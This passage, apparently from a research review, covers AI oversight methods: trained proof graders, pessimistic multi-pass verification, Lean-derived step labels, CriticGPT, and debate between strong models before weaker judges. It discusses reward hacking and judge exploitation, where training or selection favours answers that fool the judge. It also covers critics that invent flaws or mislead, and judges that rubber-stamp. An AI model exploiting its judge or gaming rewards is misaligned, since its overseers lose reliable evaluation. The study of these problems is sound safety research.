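Kong and colleagues also trained a grader, starting from the 35-billion-parameter model Intern-S2-Preview and using about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier has an easier task than DeepSeek's because it is given the expert's notes and only has to compare the critique with them. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The grader gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict. When it correctly rejects a flawed proof, it gets 0.5 if its reasons match the notes poorly, 0.75 if it finds the main error but misses smaller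 ones, and 1 if it finds everything that matters. A grader that rejects a flawed proof for an invented flaw can therefore still get 0.5, whereas DeepSeek's rule can reduce the reward to 0.

The table shows how the grader's verdicts changed as the researchers added each part of the method. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Grader | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
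|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the critique too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding the critique improved the verdicts by 2.6 points, which could be chance because the test used only 94 proofs. The largest improvement came from adding about 1,200 sound proofs to the training data. Most of the proofs sent to experts as hard cases were flawed, which had made the grader too ready to reject proofs. To produce sound ones, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept the repairs that other strong models accepted.

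The finished grader beat GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points, mostly by accepting more sound proofs. Its lead in rejecting flawed ones was only five points. Some of the overall lead may come from the reference solution in its prompt. The researchers held out individual proofs rather than whole problems, so the grader may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. Because the scores count only verdicts, they don't show how often the grader found the real error.

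Even so, this is good evidence that training on expert marks can improve evaluation. The same model's balanced F1 rose by 17.6 points before the researchers added repeated checks. They did not report whether its ability to write proofs changed, so the effect on the gap between producing and evaluating arguments is unknown.

### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

The eight-pass rule comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The grader reads a proof several times, and one objection is enough to reject it.

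Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of catching a flaw. If the passes are independent, at least one of eight will catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8). A majority vote would catch it less often than a single pass. With seven passes, at least four must object, which happens only about 13% of the time.

The strict rule also rejects some sound proofs. If each pass wrongly rejects a sound proof 3% of the time, all eight accept it with probability 0.97^8, or about 78%, so the rule rejects about 22% of sound proofs.

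The same model reading the same text tends to repeat its mistakes, so real passes are not independent. Suppose the model catches half of all flaws 60% of the time and never catches the other half. A single pass still catches 30% on average, but eight passes catch only about 50%. If the model always rejects the same 3% of sound proofs and no others, eight passes lose 3%, not 22%. When the chance of an objection varies from proof to proof, the calculation for independent passes overstates both the flaws caught and the sound proofs lost.

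In Kong and colleagues' results, one pass accepted 81.4% of sound proofs. Eight independent passes would all have accepted only about 19% of them, but the eight actual passes accepted 79.4%. Independent passes would also have caught nearly every flawed proof, while the actual passes caught 85.0%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one.

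Changing what each pass examines may work better. Huang and colleagues had a model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted from 92% to 85%.

Nie and colleagues separated finding possible errors from checking each one, much as DeepSeek does with its meta-verifier. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of correct solutions to Putnam problems. Under that limit, repeated voting by gpt-oss-120b caught 38.4% of the flawed solutions, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping. Separating the two tasks raised the share caught to 70.4%, and training the model that checks proposed errors raised it to 89.6%.

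When a strict grader rejects a proof that experts marked as sound, the proof is sometimes flawed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases where GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the benchmark's annotators accepted. In nine, it had found a critical error that the annotators missed, and in another nine it had found a minor one. The other two objections were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for a small Qwen model. Strictness therefore does much less harm with a strong grader, and expert marks are an imperfect training target.

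How strict a grader should be depends on its use. A mathematician looking for one correct proof can tolerate losing some good attempts. In *QED* (2026), a grader accepted 17 of 214 attempts at research problems, and experts confirmed all 17. That is a good result for anyone with little time to read proofs, but it doesn't show how many correct attempts the grader rejected. When the grader's verdict is used as a training reward, each false rejection also penalises the prover for good reasoning.

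### Labels from a formal proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean takes a lot of work, and many proofs never get translated. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

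In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to train graders that read ordinary prose. They had Claude models write each step of a proof both as a sentence and as Lean code, without showing the models whether the code worked. Lean then checked the steps in order. The researchers labeled the steps before the first failure "correct", and the failed step and all later ones "incorrect".

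Lean code can also fail when the mathematics is fine. A second model therefore read Lean's error message, tried once to repair mistakes in the code, and classified the remaining failures. The researchers kept only the failures that this model attributed to the mathematics. They obtained 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps without human marking.

The grader labels each step and gives an overall verdict. For a flawed proof, its reward is

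r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where R_c and R_i are the shares of correct and incorrect steps that it labels properly, and V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect and the grader flags only the sixth. Then R_c is 1, R_i is 0.5 and V is 1, so the reward is 0.65. If it flagged every step, R_c would be 0 and the reward only 0.3.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B after equal amounts of training. The first column gives the share of held-out proofs for which the model labeled every step correctly. Each of the next two columns averages the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution.

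| Training | LeanPRM's own test | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

In the second row, training on final answers raised the model's accuracy at solving problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its grading stayed the same or got slightly worse. In Chen and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, learning to solve problems had improved judging. This difference fits the idea that skill at solving problems helps a judge mainly when the judge can compare answers.

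Lean labels worked better than human ones on three of these tests and on a fourth, external benchmark. But PRM800K's human labels cover short solutions with final answers, so training on proofs may explain some of the advantage. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not try labelling the same proofs with a language model, which would have separated the effect of the Lean labels from the effect of training on proofs. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may also come from better formatting, because unreadable responses count as wrong. When the grader had to choose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than a random choice would (32.4%).

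The labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample of 30 steps from each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, without seeing their labels, and considered 13 in each category sound. Some of these steps were probably correct but had faulty code. Others may have real gaps that Claude missed, since in one published example Lean rejected an unsupported counting step that four frontier models accepted.

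Lean also checks only the code, not the prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI system can translate a written proof into Lean code that works but makes a different argument. Writing each sentence together with its code reduces this risk. The second model checks that the two agree, but that check depends on a language model's judgment.

Of the flaws in VAIR, Lean should usually reject circular arguments, missing premises and steps that depend on later ones, because it requires each claim to follow from what comes before. It could still accept a skipped step. Lean has commands that do routine arithmetic automatically, so a model could claim that Henry rode 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction, and pair the claim with a command that does it. Unless the second model objected, the step would get the label "correct",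 and training would teach the grader to accept it.

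## Handing a critique to a person or a weaker model

An alternative to training the judge is to give it a critique from a stronger model. The judge might be a contractor who rates answers for an AI company, or a small model that supplies training rewards. This could work because a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on people in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. One text was a story about a quiet king that ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game. A reader can confirm this from the last line in seconds, but might not notice it without the critique.

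People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in human-written summaries meant to mislead. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model, about as many as people working alone found in total. This implies that they found only about half as many flaws themselves as people working alone did, so the critiques partly replaced their own reading. The study did not measure whether people's overall verdicts on the summaries improved.

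Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model writes an answer, judges whether an answer contains a flaw, and writes a valid critique of that answer. A model that can detect a bad summary but can't explain what is wrong with it is little help to a person who has to check its verdict. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But the gap between critiques and yes-or-no verdicts did not clearly narrow as models grew, so even large models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out. GPT-5.5 had a similar shortfall on Kong and colleagues' proof benchmark, where it often rejected flawed proofs without identifying the real error.

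### Reviewing code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code and described it as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

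People who have planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique finds it. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with one another less, and the critics trained on those comparisons were worse. With planted bugs, a person also vouches for a specific flaw, whereas in the Self-Play Critic's game an error counts only if it makes the final answer wrong.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help, though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% on code with naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked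 necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

But critics also invent bugs. Longer critiques catch more of the real problems and contain more imaginary or trivial ones. To control this, the researchers sampled 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

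reward-model score + λ × number of passages flagged.

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and flags two passages, while another scores 1.4 and flags five. The short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9 if λ is 0.1, but the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6 if λ is 0.3. The long critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to send the reader looking for a bug that doesn't exist. By setting λ, a user can trade off catching more real bugs against raising fewer false alarms.

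Some contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already in their form, and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mostly by rejecting false objections. Without CriticGPT, they would have missed many of the real bugs.

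### A strong critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the judge's verdicts directly, without training any models. A strong model writes a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both then make two further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison protocol, called consultancy, the strong model defends its solution and nobody replies. They also tried giving the judge the solution alone, or the solution and only the critic's first message.

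They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The labels came from hidden tests for the programming problems and reference grids for the puzzles. The table gives macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, from the researchers' follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows how the critic would have scored if its own verdict had counted.

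| Strong model / judge | Task | Consultancy | Full debate | Solution only | Solution and critique | Critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 69.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 77.7 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 73.1 |
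| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.1 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 73.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the top three pairs and made no significant difference on the other two. The gain for the first pair depended partly on prompting the judge to distrust the solver's defence and work through its own test. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

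Julian Michael, who ran earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges that use both verdicts about equally often, while judges in consultancy tend to agree with the consultant. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose on the same three pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps under two conditions: the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does without a critique, and the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it.

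The table supports the condition on the critic's skill. On the three pairs that gained, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the unaided judge. On the gpt-oss pair it was about six points worse, and on the last pair the two were level. The researchers also replaced the judge in the first pair with the 122-billion-parameter model. The judge's score on the solution alone rose from 66.1 to 80.1, but its score with the critique stayed at about 84.7. The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The critic's skill seems to limit how high the judge can score, so a stronger judge, which starts closer to that limit, has less to gain.

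The researchers had a Claude Opus model review a sample of transcripts to see whether judges checked the critique. In the three pairs that gained, judges who had read a critique did some checking of their own in 91 to 100% of their correct verdicts. In the other two pairs, judges checked less often when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate.

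One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critique, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critique that gave the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

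The gpt-oss judge accepted, with 99% confidence, a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic had pointed out that the program failed on this input, but the judge wrote a table claiming that the program had a special case for 0, which it did not.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker than these examples suggest, because in the two pairs where the judge didn't check carefully, the critic was also no better than the judge. Even a careful judge may have little to gain from such a critic. A pair with a good critic and a careless judge would be needed to separate the two effects.

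Even on the successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic alone. On code, the critic was wrong about 10.7% of the solutions, and the judge that read its critique was wrong about 11.3%. The figures were 9.1% and 9.2% for the Gemini pair, and 21.9% and 20.0% for the Opus pair. In their follow-up, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behaviour is "rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems that critics get wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored zero on those problems, so this judge did some checking, but it seems to have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

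Someone who trusted these critics could have used their verdicts directly, without a judge. A separate judge is useful when the critic might mislead it, but this experiment did not test that case, because the critic could agree with the solution and no training had rewarded it for deceiving anyone. Michael raised a related objection that the protocol resembles a "scaffolded grader" more than adversarial debate.

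Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, each from a single model family, so they treat their conditions as a hypothesis. Another experiment also suggests that the judge's competence matters. In *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had a weaker model question a stronger one about the claims supporting its answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers without Sonnet changing them. Of these, 84% were right, about 30 points more than among the remaining answers. On a harder exam, the answers that weaker pairs of models accepted were sometimes no more accurate than the ones they rejected, and sometimes less accurate.

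### Which errors the critique prevented

The main benefit of debate over consultancy was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Calculated from the published counts, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. As a share of all solutions, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. False rejections changed by less than three points. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error in a training reward, because it teaches a model that a flawed answer is good enough.

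Part of this improvement comes from using consultancy as the baseline, since one-sided advocacy can make a judge more gullible. The Opus judge wrongly accepted 16.0% of all solutions when it saw only the solution, 27.7% after consultancy and 18.5% after debate. For this judge, debate avoided most of the increase seen with consultancy but did not reduce false acceptances below the solution-only rate. It did reduce false rejections, from 21.0% to 0.8%. For the Qwen and Gemini judges, a critique lowered false acceptances even compared with reading the solution alone.

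The baseline matters even more in the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026. They count the gpt-oss pair as a success because the judge scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. But the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, so the critique did not improve its score. Of the three pairs tested on mathematics, only the larger Qwen pair scored higher with a critique (70.9) than with the solution alone (64.1).

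The speeches after the critic's first message made little difference. On the three pairs that gained on code and puzzles, the judge's verdict was the same before and after those speeches on 94 to 99% of problems. For the weakest judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving its score. A single critique is therefore a more efficient way to label solutions, although speeches that leave a verdict unchanged might still be useful for training the debaters.

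### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and weaker AI models, acting as judges, respond to debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research until it decided such flights weren't viable. Each debater defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

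The study included 507 people across five experiments. In the main experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Another 80 questioned a consultant, which argued for either the true or the false statement. The results below come from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
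| Changed to the true statement, of those who began wrong | 35% | 41% |
| Changed to the false statement, of those who began right | 11% | 44% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The consultant moved people toward the correct answer about as often as away from it, and left them more confident. Debate moved people toward the correct answer more often than away from it. This is better evidence that debate helped than the rise in accuracy, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and, with only 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably above 50%. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

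Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to language models. The table shows accuracy for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

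Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Five of these six models finished more than 20 points ahead of people, although the study's title could suggest that people are the better judges. The models already knew most of the facts and had little room to improve.

To make room for improvement, the researchers told each model to hold a general belief about the subject, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. Accuracy before the debate then fell to around 50%. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five commercial models, GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), so the title is also too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when given a false belief, dropping from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the prompt told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons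 in the debate. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues recount earlier experiments that support this, in which debate beat consultancy on questions about a passage the judge couldn't see, and the advantage weakened when the judge could read it. Someone who has never heard of Concorde learns a decisive fact from the debate about supersonic flight. A critique of a mathematical solution usually can't supply such a fact, because the judge already has the problem and the argument. It can only point out something the judge could have worked out.

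### Selecting solutions that survive criticism

A better verdict also helps in choosing between solutions. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested this on 28 hard programming tasks, ARC puzzles and Lean proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Arcadia instructed it not to concede, even if the solution was right. A smaller Qwen model then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

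The researchers used best-of-n selection, which draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge likes most. Among N solutions ranked from worst to best, the one with rank r has a probability of

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

of being the final choice. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% in a random draw. Raising n roughly imitates reinforcement learning, which also shifts a model towards whatever the judge approves.

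Without a critic, stronger selection on ten programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. This is judge exploitation, in which selection favours solutions that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Adding a critique removed the effect on these problems and also improved the choice of Lean proofs. The researchers then selected among the critiques too, favouring those that most reduced the judge's confidence. This made almost no further difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

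The example critiques show why a more damaging critique isn't necessarily a better one. In one problem, a program used a guessed formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For two arms with one point each, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, so it found no counterexample, and the judge put the probability that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique calculated 4 and claimed a counterexample, and the probability fell to zero. The true value is 5: one step to reach the first point, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other. The program was wrong, as the stronger critique claimed, but faulty arithmetic convinced the judge, which had to answer in one word and so had no room to redo the calculation.

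Rebuttals affected the results here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. They improved the selected solutions on programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on Lean proofs. A critic that is not allowed to concede will raise many false objections, which may give a rebuttal more to correct.

Some of the critic's benefit may come from averaging rather than from what the critiques say. Without selection among the critiques, a solution's score is the judge's average over all 50 of them, which removes some of the judge's random error. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging had a large effect, while favouring the harshest critiques had little effect in most settings. Having the judge score each solution 50 times without a critique would show how much the critiques themselves contribute. The study measured only the accuracy of the selected solutions, not how often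 the judge's verdicts were right.

### What can pass from critic to judge

A judge can check a critique's claims or simply copy its verdict. The contractors who deleted CriticGPT's invented bugs were checking claims. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study may often have been copying, since they scored about as well as their critics. Both improve the judge's verdict when the critic is right, but only checking can catch the critic's mistakes.

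These studies provide no evidence that either makes the judge more skilled, because none of them tested whether a judge found more flaws on its own afterwards. Carro and colleagues came closest. They asked 89 people about a different statement on the same subject as the debate they had read, and 58.4% answered correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. Even a clear success would have shown that people had learned about the subject, not that they had become better at checking arguments.

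A judge that relies on its critic also misses the errors the critic misses. In a pilot debate on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic endorse a solution that reached the right final answer without proving its central claim. Their main experiments labelled solutions only by hidden tests and reference grids, so they can't show how often this happens.

A judge who is told that the bike-trip solution never uses the 15 miles can check this just by searching the text for that number. But a critic has to find the flaw first, and Claude Fable 5 caught more than three times as many of the VAIR flaws as o1. Researchers could give Fable's critiques to o1 and measure how many more flaws it catches. They could also mix in false critiques of sound solutions to see whether o1 checks the objections or simply believes them.

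## Google DeepMind's debate training with a weaker judge

If a critique can improve a verdict, it might also improve training that uses verdicts as rewards. In debate training, models earn reward by winning arguments before a judge. Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 on competition mathematics, with a judge weaker than the model it supervised. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer than without a critic, and the model learned to solve slightly more problems. But the judge did not become better at checking solutions.

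### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose answers they can't check unaided. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each copy for winning. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

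Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the one line of argument that the debaters think will settle the matter, rather than every argument about every destination.

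The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues say the claim must be tested for each kind of question and each kind of judge.

The claim clearly holds for some mathematical questions. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, which is about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count all the primes. The debater must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 such rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

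In the language of complexity theory, let H be a judge that can do only polynomial-time checks. The debater who defends an answer to question q can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that the debater can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever the opponent replies at each turn, respond so that the judge eventually accepts. With one statement and no opponent, the judge can settle problems in NP. With a polynomial number of alternating statements, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues treat it only as an analogy for debates between real models.

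They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each announced a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player had to be able to beat all nine possible lies, and did so on 88.9% of the images. The same fixed judge was used in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the choice of pixels.

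Irving and colleagues worried that, during training, two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and lying would then work again. They also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an unfair advantage.

### Training debaters on short stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters that did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

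The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies, but did not train it on the new debates. Without fine-tuning, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played the debate on from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. If speeches 0 and 1 led to average confidences r₀ and r₁, training pushed the model to prefer speech 0 with probability

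P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁))),

where γ was 7 for debate. If the confidences were 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the target was about 80%.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 questions, a gain too large to attribute to chance. The trained consultant persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

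Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge read to find out why debate helped. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over models from different points in training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from the judge seeing evidence for both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other added only two points, and the judge was just as accurate in debates with a single round of speeches, where no one could reply. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that debate works because debaters refute each other.

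The trained debater also quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training. Those quotations gave the judge information it otherwise lacked, something a critique of a mathematical solution usually can't do.

### How the DeepMind experiment worked

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

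The larger model played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a short critique of it. The judge read both and decided whether the solver's final answer was right. Each player could reason before writing, but neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

The judge voted eight times on each debate. The solver earned the share of votes it received, and the critic earned the remaining share. For example, six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers to measure the results but not to reward either player.

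To train the model on one turn of a debate, the researchers kept the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of that turn, and ran each resulting debate through to the judge's verdict. They then updated the model on that turn alone. About half of each batch trained the solver and half trained the critic, and both halves updated the same network.

In the baseline, the judge ruled on the solution without a critique. In a longer form of debate, the solver wrote a rebuttal after the critique. The researchers also trained a solver on the true answers, which shows roughly what a solver could achieve with a perfect judge of final answers.

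After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They think it doesn't matter if the critic misleads, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

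The table gives each method's peak accuracy on held-out problems and the lower end of its 95% interval.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak by 4.67 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

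(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share is very uncertain. It would be 23% if the actual peak for debate were at the lower end of its interval. It would be 66% if instead the peak for true answers were at the lower end of its interval, which comes from a single training run.

The intervals are also too narrow. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are much harder than others. With m attempts per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If m were 8 and ρ were 0.5, the standard error would roughly double, and the probability would fall to about 92%. These values are only illustrative, but they show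 that the evidence for debate's higher peak could be fairly weak.

The difference after accuracy peaks matters more than the difference at the peak. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The researchers used the true answers to find the peaks. A developer who needs a judge wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't tell when to stop training and would probably train past the peak. Comparing the methods at their peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice.

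Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

### How the judge's verdicts held up

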